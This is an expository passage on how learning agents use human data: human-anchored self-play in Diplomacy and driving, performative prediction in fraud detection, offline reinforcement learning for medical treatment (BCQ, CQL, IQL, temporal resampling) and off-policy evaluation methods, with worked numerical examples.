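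A high λ also preserves human mistakes. Suppose one action is worth 0.1 more than the usual one but people take it only 1% of the time. With λ at 1, the agent takes it 1.1% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, 99.6%. If the human model gives an action zero probability, the agent will never take it at any λ above zero, however good it is. An agent anchored to the decisions of one hospital's doctors would likewise repeat a mistake that they all made.

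A modest penalty can still improve play. Jacob and colleagues tested their Diplomacy program in games against six imitation agents. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better. These values of λ apply only to Diplomacy's scoring, since multiplying all rewards by ten would require a λ ten times as large.

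An agent can also use different values of λ for different purposes. In the 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called Diplodocus that predicts the other players using a mixture of values, since some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue points. It then chooses its own move with a low λ, so it can expect human conventions without copying all the human errors.

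### Testing the remedy against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. The ranks below use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

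| Program | How it learned | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against an imitation model of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

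The gap of 14 points between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not luck. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be luck. The tournament is therefore good evidence for using human data but weak evidence for this particular way of using it. Better evidence for the penalty comes from games against a mixed population of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of about one point. DORA lost the superiority it had in the two-player game because its conventions were unfamiliar, but it was still about an average player.

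Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), extended the method to full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately in writing. Its planner uses the same kind of penalty to predict everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, and chooses a move for Cicero. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan, and filters remove many of those that are nonsensical or would give away too much. In 40 online league games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

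The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and the researchers suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's occasional mistakes go unnoticed. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. This would be a serious weakness in real negotiations between parties who have to deal with each other for years, such as an employer and a union.

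Another obstacle is the shortage of data. Cicero's researchers had records of 125,261 games played by people, including 40,408 with conversations, which contained almost 13 million messages. Few real negotiations leave comparable records, and those that become public may be unrepresentative. *LCIA Self-Play*, a synthetic benchmark inspired by the London Court of International Arbitration, includes this problem of unrepresentative public records. Predictors trained on the public part of its cases had a calibration error (the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) of 0.017 on that part and 0.120 on the hidden population. Self-play that respected the procedural rules improved results with the most difficult hidden type of party from 0.510 to 0.626. But the parties were all synthetic, so the benchmark cannot show how real companies would respond.

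### Driving, the best counterexample

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) showed that self-play without human data can work well for driving, even though driving requires cooperation with strangers. Its simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. After practising for 1.6 billion kilometres, the policy achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

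Self-play has succeeded in driving partly because the designers of a simulator can supply many of the conventions themselves. Cars can't learn from self-play alone whether a country drives on the left or the right, but a map can show the direction of each lane, and the reward can favour following it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a recipe based on Gigaflow's to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They rewarded cars for keeping to their lane and penalised them for running red lights. Designers have no comparable record of how people expect to be treated in a negotiation.

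Drivers can also deal with most misunderstandings by slowing down. This usually delays them only a few seconds, whichever convention the other driver follows, whereas a Diplomacy player who waits to see what an ally will do misses the attack.

The practice partners also differ more than ordinary copies do. Both Gigaflow and the Tartu project randomise the rewards, so some simulated drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else while others barely try to avoid them. A policy training among these drivers would soon crash if it relied on all of them to drive carefully.

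Where the designers left a convention out, the cars again settled on one that differed from human drivers'. Sisask and colleagues did not penalise cars for crossing give-way lines, because a car need not stop there if the road is clear. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, timed so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, which is the opposite of the Estonian traffic rule. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The policy handled pedestrians less well. In 15% of the tests in which a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the car drove across in front of them.

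This does not show that Gigaflow would make the same mistakes. The two Tartu models were about a tenth of its size and scored 29 and 30 on a standard benchmark, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Gigaflow also committed hardly any stop-sign violations. A more complete reward might correct some of the failures, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general formula for whether a car has given way properly. They suggest adding human data, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does.

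The driving results don't show how a human driver would react to the policy's habits, or how the policy would cope with that reaction. Gigaflow's very long intervals between incidents come from a self-play evaluation, where the other cars ran the same policy. In the benchmark based on recorded traffic, Sisask and colleagues used a simple car-following formula to control the other vehicles.

Researchers disagree about how much human data to use. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for self-play on real roads, and it rewards the policy for staying close to a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitating recorded drivers prevents a policy from exploring beyond what those drivers did. This matters for safety because self-play produces many dangerous encounters that, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026),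 are extremely rare in records of human driving. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human data but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics and rewards, whereas Gigaflow makes them all move in the same way. Diplodocus's method suggests a compromise in which human records shape the policy's predictions about other drivers more than they restrict its own driving.

### Adversaries who learn from the defence

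Fraudsters and attackers have interests mostly opposed to the defender's, so a bank could train a fraud detector against a copy that plays the thief. However, the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games covers only moves that exist in the simulator. The copy may become very good at the kinds of fraud the designers included, but it will never invent a kind they left out. The game is also not quite zero-sum, because a bank that blocks an honest customer's payment loses business without any thief gaining from it.

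Even when the rules are complete, a trained policy only approximates an equilibrium, and a determined opponent can exploit the difference. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the two-player version of DORA, which had beaten top human players. They froze the program and trained others to exploit it. The best exploiter won 90.5% of its games, and 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play.

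Those exploiters could practise against DORA as often as they liked. Fraudsters with a stock of stolen card numbers have a limited version of the same advantage, because they learn something about a bank's defence each time it accepts or declines a payment. The bank can't practise against real fraudsters whenever it wants. It can hire people to attack its systems, but they may not think of what a real criminal would try.

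Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general way to describe what happens next. Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it was meant to predict, as when traders act on a forecast of a share price. Perdomo and colleagues therefore write the distribution as D(θ), the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. They define the model's performative risk as

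PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the model's loss, or error, on a case z, and E denotes the average. The model is judged on data it helped to create. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. With fraud, predicting an outcome often makes it less likely. If a model blocks large transfers, large frauds will soon become less common and small ones more common.

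The usual response is to retrain the model repeatedly on the new data. If this process settles, it ends at a performatively stable model, which is the best possible model for the data it produces. It may not be the model with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. In a version with specific numbers, people belong to one of two groups, x = 1 or x = −1. The model predicts that an event will happen to a person with probability 0.5 + θx. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, so the prediction somewhat influences the outcome.

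Starting with θ at 0, retraining produces 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At that point the model predicts 75% for the first group, and the event happens to 75% of them. But the average squared error is lowest when θ is one third, where the model predicts 83% for the first group and the event happens to 77%. The exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the two groups' outcome rates, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning about people from steering them in this way. A bank would not be better off with a model that became more accurate by steering borrowers into default.

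Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to any method of continual learning whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. But a stable model can still be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods designed to find a stable model converge to the one with the highest performative risk.

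Fraud fits this theory only loosely, although *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as a case of it. The theory requires that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data. But a fraudster who has probed a model for a month knows more about it than on the first day, and will behave differently even if the bank has changed nothing. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes, the theory also assumes that people respond smoothly, and doesn't model what they want. A gang that switches from card fraud to fake invoices violates that assumption. A bank's records have a related limitation, because they show how fraudsters behaved against the old model, and that behaviour will start to change as soon as the bank switches on a new one.

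## Learning from past decisions without new trials

Patient records go out of date more slowly than records of fraudsters, who change their tactics to avoid being caught. Hospitals record each patient's condition, what the doctors did and what happened next. A program can train on these records any number of times without affecting any patient. The policy that produced the records, here the doctors' usual way of choosing treatments, is called the behaviour policy.

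One way for a program to use the records is to imitate the doctors by behavioural cloning, the method behind the human models in Overcooked, and take the action it predicts they would take. Imitation ignores outcomes, so the program can't tell good decisions from bad ones, and it usually performs about as well as the people it copies. It can also do worse, because one small mistake may put a patient in a condition that the doctors never let arise, where the program has no example to follow.

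Offline reinforcement learning uses the outcomes as well, and looks for a policy better than the one that produced the records. One way it can improve on the doctors is called stitching. Suppose one patient was treated well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, and another badly on Monday and well on Tuesday. If both were in a similar condition on Monday night, the program can combine the first patient's Monday treatment with the second's Tuesday treatment, a course neither patient received, whereas a program that imitates the doctors would copy the bad treatment too.

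### The treatment nobody tried

The example below shows how the obvious method of learning from past decisions fails. The method is to use the records to estimate each treatment's value, which is the probability that a patient given it recovers, and choose the treatment with the highest estimate.

| Treatment | True value | Times in the records | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 900 | 0.61 |
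| B | 0.55 | 100 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |

The doctors' patients recovered 59.5% of the time. A program that imitated the doctors' most common choice would give everyone A, and 60% would recover. A program that chose the treatment with the highest estimated recovery rate would give everyone C, and only 20% would recover.

The estimates for A and B are nearly right because they are based on many recorded outcomes. C has no recorded outcomes, so a neural network's estimate for it depends on whatever the network learned about other treatments and other patients. Such guesses can do damage even if they aren't optimistic on average. If there were ten untried treatments, all truly worth 0.20, and the guesses typically missed by 0.3 in either direction, the highest of the ten guesses would average about 0.66, which is still higher than the estimate for A.

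A program that could run trials would soon correct its mistake. If it gave C to ten patients, about two would recover, and its estimate would fall sharply. The offline program keeps its estimate of 0.75 however often it goes over the data, because none of its 1,000 records involves C. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this kind of mistake extrapolation error. They point out that it can be useful in online learning, because it leads the agent to try the actions it has the least data on.

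The error also spreads to treatments that the doctors did use. Many programs use Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The network trains towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every possible next action a′, including untried ones. Suppose that yesterday's treatment led to the state in the table, with no reward in between. With γ at 0.99, its target is 0.99 × 0.75, or 0.74, when it should be 0.59. Yesterday's treatment now looks better than it is, and the error moves back another day.

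Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this is with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second test, an agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon preferred actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task. Good records are therefore not enough to prevent this failure, and an expert's records may even be a poor guide to which actions go wrong, since experts seldom take them.

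### Three ways of staying close to the records

The simplest remedy is to forbid actions that are missing from the records. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains an imitation model alongside the value estimates and considers only actions that are likely under that model. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) adapts BCQ to a fixed list of actions. This version divides each action's probability under the imitation model by that of the most likely action, and keeps the action only if the ratio exceeds a threshold. In the table, the ratios are 1 for A, 0.11 for B and 0 for C. With a threshold of 0.05, the program chooses between A and B and picks A. A threshold of zero gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of one gives imitation.

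The threshold can also exclude a good treatment. Suppose the records had shown B to be better than A, with an estimate of 0.70. A threshold of 0.05 would let the program discover this, but a threshold of 0.3 would forbid B, even if the hospital had a million records, including 100,000 of patients who took B. This is because the threshold applies to the share of patients who took a treatment, not the amount of evidence about it.

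In the 2019 tests on Atari games, the records came from a single half-trained program that often made deliberately random moves. Many existing offline methods scored below that program. BCQ matched or beat the program with its random moves removed. This is useful but, according to the paper, resembles a robust form of imitation.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) permits every action but lowers the estimates of those that the records don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error, so that training minimises

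α · [E_μ Q(s, a) − E_b Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here E_b is the average over the actions that the doctors took, and E_μ is the average over a distribution μ that favours actions with high current estimates. The penalty pushes the second average down and the first one up, and α sets its strength. If the program stores a separate number for each action, each update becomes

new Q(a) = target − α · [μ(a)/b(a) − 1]

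where b(a) is the action's share of the records. The next table applies this to the three treatments, using the model's estimates as targets. It sets α to 0.01 and makes μ(a) proportional to exp Q(a), as one version of the method does. Because the formula can't divide by zero, C gets a share of 0.001, as if one patient had received it.

| Treatment | Estimate | μ | Share of records | Change | New estimate |
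|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.326 | 0.9 | +0.006 | 0.616 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.298 | 0.1 | −0.020 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.001 | −3.74 | −2.99 |

C falls from first place to last, and the program chooses A. A probability of recovery can't be −2.99, but that doesn't matter because the program needs only the ranking. The strength of the penalty, α, matters more because it can change the ranking. If B's estimate were 0.70, an update with α at 0.01 would keep B ahead of A, 0.676 to 0.617. With α at 0.05, A would lead 0.643 to 0.581, and the program would follow the doctors' habit despite the evidence for B.

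Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α the method does not overestimate the value of its own policy, at least in simple settings. The proof does not cover deep neural networks, but the method behaved as intended in tests with them. On one set of hopping-robot records, the standard precaution of taking the lower of two networks' estimates overestimated the policy's value by 26 trillion. Conservative Q-learning underestimated it by about 7, and a simpler version without the E_b term underestimated it by 157. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the simpler version too conservative.

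Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns without evaluating untried actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum in the target with V(s′), an estimate of how well the better recorded actions do in the next state. V is an expectile, a type of average that can give more weight to values above it than to values below it. At level 0.9, values above V count nine times as much, which pulls V upwards. If A is worth 0.61 and B 0.70, the ordinary average over the 1,000 records is 0.619 and the 0.9 expectile is 0.655. As the level approaches 1, V approaches 0.70, the value of the best recorded treatment, and the estimate for C is never used.

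The method keeps Q and V separate because some patients recover by luck after a poor treatment, and an expectile taken directly over outcomes would overrate that treatment. Q first averages over the possible outcomes of each treatment, and V then takes an expectile of those averages across treatments.

The last step is weighted imitation, in which each recorded action counts in proportion to exp[(Q − V)/λ]. This gives the same formula that the human-anchored Diplomacy programs use. With λ at 0.1, the program would choose B for 21% of patients, compared with the doctors' 10%. With λ at 0.01, it would choose B almost every time. Each of the three methods has a setting that controls how far the policy may move from the records, and someone has to choose it without trying the policy on patients.

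### When offline learning beats imitation

These methods are more complicated than imitation, and they don't always do better. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, using a number C* that measures how well the records cover the best policy. For each action in each state, they divide how often the best policy would take it by how often it appears in the records. C* is the largest of these ratios. In the original table, the best policy always chooses A, so C* is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If B were the best treatment, C* would be 10. If C were, C* would be infinite, and no guarantee would apply.

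For tasks in which the total reward is at most 1, the upper limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy are, apart from constants and logarithms,

imitation: (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

offline learning: √(C* · S · H/N) + C* · S · H/N

S is the number of states, N is the number of records, and H is the horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. More records shrink every term except (C* − 1) · H/2, because more examples of a mistake only help an imitator copy it. Even if C* is only 1.01, imitation's limit never falls below 0.1 when H is 20. But if the records come from a perfect expert, C* is 1 and that term vanishes. Imitation then does about as well as any method can in the worst case.

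Offline learning therefore helps most when tasks are long and records are imperfect. According to the 2022 analysis, it also helps when the reward comes only at the end and when the exact choice matters in only a few states. Under such conditions, it can outperform imitation even if both learn from an expert.

In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026), implicit Q-learning matched or beat imitation in most tests on 16 simulated walking robots. With expert records, the two methods nearly tied at walking forwards, scoring 63.4 and 63.3 points. With records from the robots' whole training, from first steps to expert, implicit Q-learning scored 54.6 to imitation's 49.7 forwards and 51.9 to 42.9 backwards. When 70% of the data came from early in training, implicit Q-learning still did better forwards but did worse backwards,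 scoring 38.7 to imitation's 41.4.

In the 2020 tests of conservative Q-learning, the largest gains came from records that mixed an expert's actions with random ones. On one such task, imitation scored 1.3 and conservative Q-learning scored 92.5. In the larger mazes, where a robot had to join pieces of different recorded routes, imitation scored zero and conservative Q-learning scored between 15 and 61. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning's performance falls as the share of random data grows.

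Imitation may also score poorly in some cases because the model is too simple. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that can represent only one typical action, with some spread around it, may steer into the obstacle. The 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* reports that imitation does about as well as many popular offline methods when the model can represent several distinct choices. Beating a simple imitation model is therefore not enough to show that a medical program learned much from outcomes.

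The offline learning results with robots depend on records that show exactly what the robot sensed and did, and in what order. Medical researchers often change the order of events in hospital records before training begins, so those results may not carry over to medicine. Hospital records otherwise seem well suited to offline learning, since doctors are competent but inconsistent, treatment involves many steps, and whether the patient survives is known only at the end.

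### Changing the time step of the records

Doctors and nurses act at irregular times. They may adjust a drip within minutes when a patient gets worse, and leave it alone for hours when the patient is stable. Standard learning algorithms are easier to use with regular steps, so researchers often resample the records into time bins of perhaps four hours and average what happened in each. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare and found that 43 used resampled data. Only three had tested their policies prospectively on people.

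Resampling patient records into fixed time bins can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 10:20 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:34. The recommended way of making one-hour bins pairs each action with the previous hour's measurements, so that the program can't use later ones. In the resampled record, the nurse therefore raises the insulin in response to the normal glucose of 9 to 10 o'clock, and the jump seems to follow. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips and found that, even with one-hour bins, the order was reversed in more than 70% of the cases where staff had responded to high or low glucose. Averaging the readings in a bin can also hide dangerous ones. A glucose of 3 mmol/L is too low and 12 is too high, but they average to a healthy 7.5.

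The researchers ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes to measure the effect on learned policies. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. They assigned 18 patients to training, 6 to validation and 6 to the final test. A competent but imperfect program acted as the doctor and generated 10 million steps of records. It could change the insulin dose only at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

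The researchers prepared four versions of these records: one unprocessed, one interpolated so that every 10-minute step counted as a new decision, one averaged over two-hour bins and one averaged over four-hour bins. They trained policies on each version with imitation learning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, with 50 runs per combination, then ran the policies on the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours.

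Both offline methods did much better than the simulated doctor when trained on unprocessed records. Their performance was lower with interpolated records, lower still with two-hour bins and lowest with four-hour bins, which many sepsis studies have used. All the policies trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than those trained on unprocessed records. The scores reflect clinical harm because an episode ended early if glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L. Nearly every episode ended this way when the policy had learned by imitation from binned records.

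Interpolation keeps events in the right order but misrepresents how often the dose can change. A policy trained to decide every 10 minutes may choose a dose that is harmless for 10 minutes but dangerous if continued for two hours.

The usual check before a clinical trial, predicting a policy's results from the records, would have missed the problem. On the binned records, a standard prediction method forecast returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. It was reasonably accurate for the two offline methods when the records were unprocessed or interpolated. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and giving the algorithm the length of each decision, so that it discounts a reward two hours away more than one 10 minutes away.

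The effect may be larger or smaller in real hospitals. The simulated doctor's intervals were purely random, whereas real staff check on the sickest patients more often, and the simulator provides far fewer facts than a hospital does. But the reversals in the insulin records came from real patients, so the problem isn't an artefact of the simulator.

### Is a conservative policy a safe one?

Implicit and conservative Q-learning both avoid actions that the records don't support, but this didn't make their policies safe in the diabetes trial. The programs had plenty of data, but the binned data were misleading, and a penalty on rare actions doesn't correct a false pattern that is common. If treatment A cured only 30% of patients but faulty records put the rate at 61%, all three remedies would still choose A, and its 900 records would make it look like the cautious choice. Confounding, as when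 doctors give one treatment mainly to the sickest patients, can cause the same kind of error. Zhao concludes that conservatism is "not a certificate of clinical safety" and that these methods reduce guessing beyond the data but cannot supply causal knowledge that the data lack.

Checking actions one at a time also leaves some dangerous plans untested. Suppose doctors give a high dose on 10% of days, independently of what they did the day before. A high dose on any given day is then common in the records, but only one patient in 100,000 would get it five days running, so a hospital with 1,000 records probably has no example of what happens. Fujimoto and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018 and wanted the policy to prefer both familiar actions and actions that lead to familiar states. Their method trains two value networks and relies mainly on the lower of the two estimates, which penalises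 unfamiliar states.

Conservatism can also make a method undervalue a good treatment. If C cured 95% of patients, conservative Q-learning would still estimate its value at −2.99, because the penalty depends on how often doctors used the treatment and on the model's guess, not on how well it works. Implicit Q-learning has a similar limit. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that its estimate for a state can't exceed the value of the best action in the records. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that methods that add imitation to value learning are also limited, because imitating poor recorded actions keeps the policy from using better ones suggested by its own value estimates.

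AlphaZero had no such limit, because it could try a strange move and see whether it won. Refusing to try C is still the right decision for a program that has only the records, but it means that offline learning can't make the kind of discovery people value self-play for. Offline learning can still find new combinations of familiar actions, such as the good Monday followed by the good Tuesday. These can be real improvements, but no patient has followed them from start to finish. Zhao therefore treats a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of it remains untested.

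## Estimating how an untried policy would perform

Before a hospital uses an untried policy, it needs some idea of how good the policy is. The designers of a chess program could let it play 1,000 games and count the wins. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records of what happened under a different policy to try to estimate how the new one would have performed.

### Counting some patients more than others

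Suppose doctors gave a drug to 100 of 1,000 similar patients, and 70 of the 100 survived. Of the other 900, 540 survived, so overall survival was 61%. A new policy would give the drug to 90% of such patients.

Importance sampling estimates the result by counting patients more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the doctors' policy to give the treatment they received. Each patient's weight is the probability of that treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. A patient who got the drug has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a patient who did not has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The estimated survival rate is (9 × 70 + 0.11 × 540)/1,000, or about 69%.

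When a patient's treatment involves several decisions, the ratios multiply:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

Here π is the new policy, b is the doctors' policy, and T is the number of decisions. The estimated value of the new policy is then

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ)/n

where G is each patient's total reward and n is the number of patients. This method needs no model of the disease. If the evaluator knows the doctors' probabilities, and the doctors sometimes took every action that the new policy might take, the estimate is correct on average. But that average is over many sets of records, and a hospital has only one.

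### Five decisions in a row

Suppose doctors decide whether to give a drug on five occasions. They give it 10% of the time, while the new policy would give it 90% of the time. The new policy would give the drug on all five occasions to about 59% of patients, but the doctors did so for only one in 100,000, as in the earlier example of high doses on five days running. Each patient who got the drug every time therefore has a weight of 9⁵, or 59,049.

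A typical set of 1,000 records contains no patient who got the drug on all five occasions. Most of the total weight belongs to about eight patients who got it on three of the five, with a weight of 9 each. The weights add up to about 80, when they should add up to 1,000, so even if every patient survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy would be about 8%. If the records did include a patient who got the drug all five times and survived, the estimate would be over 5,900%.

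Weighted importance sampling avoids these absurd figures by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. It doesn't fix the shortage of relevant patients. In the typical set, the estimate depends mainly on the eight patients who got the drug three times, although 92% of the new policy's patients would get it four or five times. In the rare set, it depends almost entirely on one patient.

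Effective sample size measures how serious this shortage is. The usual formula is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. In the example with one decision, the 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 123. With five decisions, each effective patient requires about 35,000 records in the long run, so an effective sample size of 100 would require about 3.5 million. The formula can also be too optimistic because it ignores patients who are missing from the records. In the typical set of 1,000, it gives an effective sample size of about 10.

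Importance sampling can be impractical even for two decisions if doctors strongly prefer some treatments. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated policies for stroke patients whose treatment involved two decisions among six options. Doctors chose the most common option about 35 times as often as the least common. The effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894 patients (0.21%), so Rhee ruled out importance sampling.

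### Predicting outcomes one step at a time

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses a model to predict outcomes, which avoids multiplying weights. The model estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if a patient in state s gets treatment a and the new policy makes all later decisions. It trains towards the target

r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum covers every possible next action a′. Q-learning uses the same kind of target, but takes the value of the best next action. FQE takes the average over the actions that the new policy would choose, because its purpose is to evaluate that policy and not to improve it.

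In the example with five decisions, FQE effectively starts from the last one. Suppose 70% of patients in a certain condition survive with the drug and 60% without it. The new policy gives the drug 90% of the time, so reaching this condition has a value of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.69. FQE uses that figure as the target for the previous decision, and repeats the process back to the first. Each step needs patients who got the drug at that decision, of whom there are about 100 in 1,000 records, rather than patients who got it all five times.

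In exchange, FQE requires stronger assumptions. If one dose of the drug is harmless but four are poisonous, the method will miss the danger unless the patient's state includes earlier doses and the records include people who received four. The model must also be able to represent the true values, and its estimates for rare treatments may be wrong.

An option that takes less computation is to use the values that the learning program assigned to its own policy. These direct estimates tend to be too high, like the estimate that made the untried treatment C look best. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that they were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. A 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens, which Rhee cites, found that FQE could put policies in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, while the correlation for direct estimates was below 0.3.

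### Correcting the model with the records

Doubly robust estimators start with a model's prediction and use weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + w · (r − Q(s, aᵢ))

where aᵢ is the treatment the patient actually received and r is the actual outcome. The sum is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the remaining term is the model's error on this patient, multiplied by the importance weight.

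In the example with one decision, suppose the model predicts 80% survival with the drug, when the true rate is 70%. It then predicts 78% survival under the new policy. Among the 100 patients who got the drug, the model predicted 80 survivors, but only 70 survived. The correction is therefore 9 × (−10)/1,000, or minus 9 percentage points. Adding this to 78% gives the correct answer, 69%.

The method also works if the model is right and the weights are wrong. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes the doctors gave the drug to 20% of patients. Plain importance sampling would then estimate survival at 38%. The doubly robust estimate would still be 69%, because a correct model has no average error for the weights to multiply. If both mistakes occur, the doubly robust estimate is 73.5%, which is wrong but closer than the estimate from either method alone.

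For a sequence of decisions, the evaluator applies the correction at each step and again multiplies the weights together. The weights now scale only the model's errors, which are usually smaller than the rewards. But after five decisions like those above, a single patient with a weight of 59,049 could still dominate the estimate.

### When the sickest patients get the drug

All these methods assume that the records contain every important reason why doctors treated some patients differently from others. The table uses a drug with no effect to show what can go wrong when a reason is missing.

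| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

The drug appears to nearly double the death rate because doctors gave it mostly to people who were more likely to die, a problem called confounding by severity. If the records show how ill each patient was, an evaluator can compare equally ill patients and find that the drug has no effect. Otherwise, importance sampling, FQE and doubly robust estimators will all wrongly rate a policy of never using the drug as a great improvement. Adding more records would make these estimates more precise without correcting the bias.

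Real records usually show only part of how sick a patient is. They include blood pressure and laboratory results but may omit a doctor's impression that the patient is sicker than those results indicate. Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is, for example when doctors withhold it from patients they expect to die regardless of treatment.

Researchers cannot measure the effect of a factor that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

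RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a treatment seems to lower the risk, the researcher first inverts the risk ratio (RR). For a drug that appears to halve deaths, the RR of 0.5 becomes 2, and the E-value is 3.4. To explain away that benefit, an unrecorded factor would need to be 3.4 times as common in one treatment group as in the other and also multiply the risk of death by 3.4. A factor that strong would be hard to overlook, but smaller apparent benefits are much easier to explain away.

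### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records is the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that sepsis can cause with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the program in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018).

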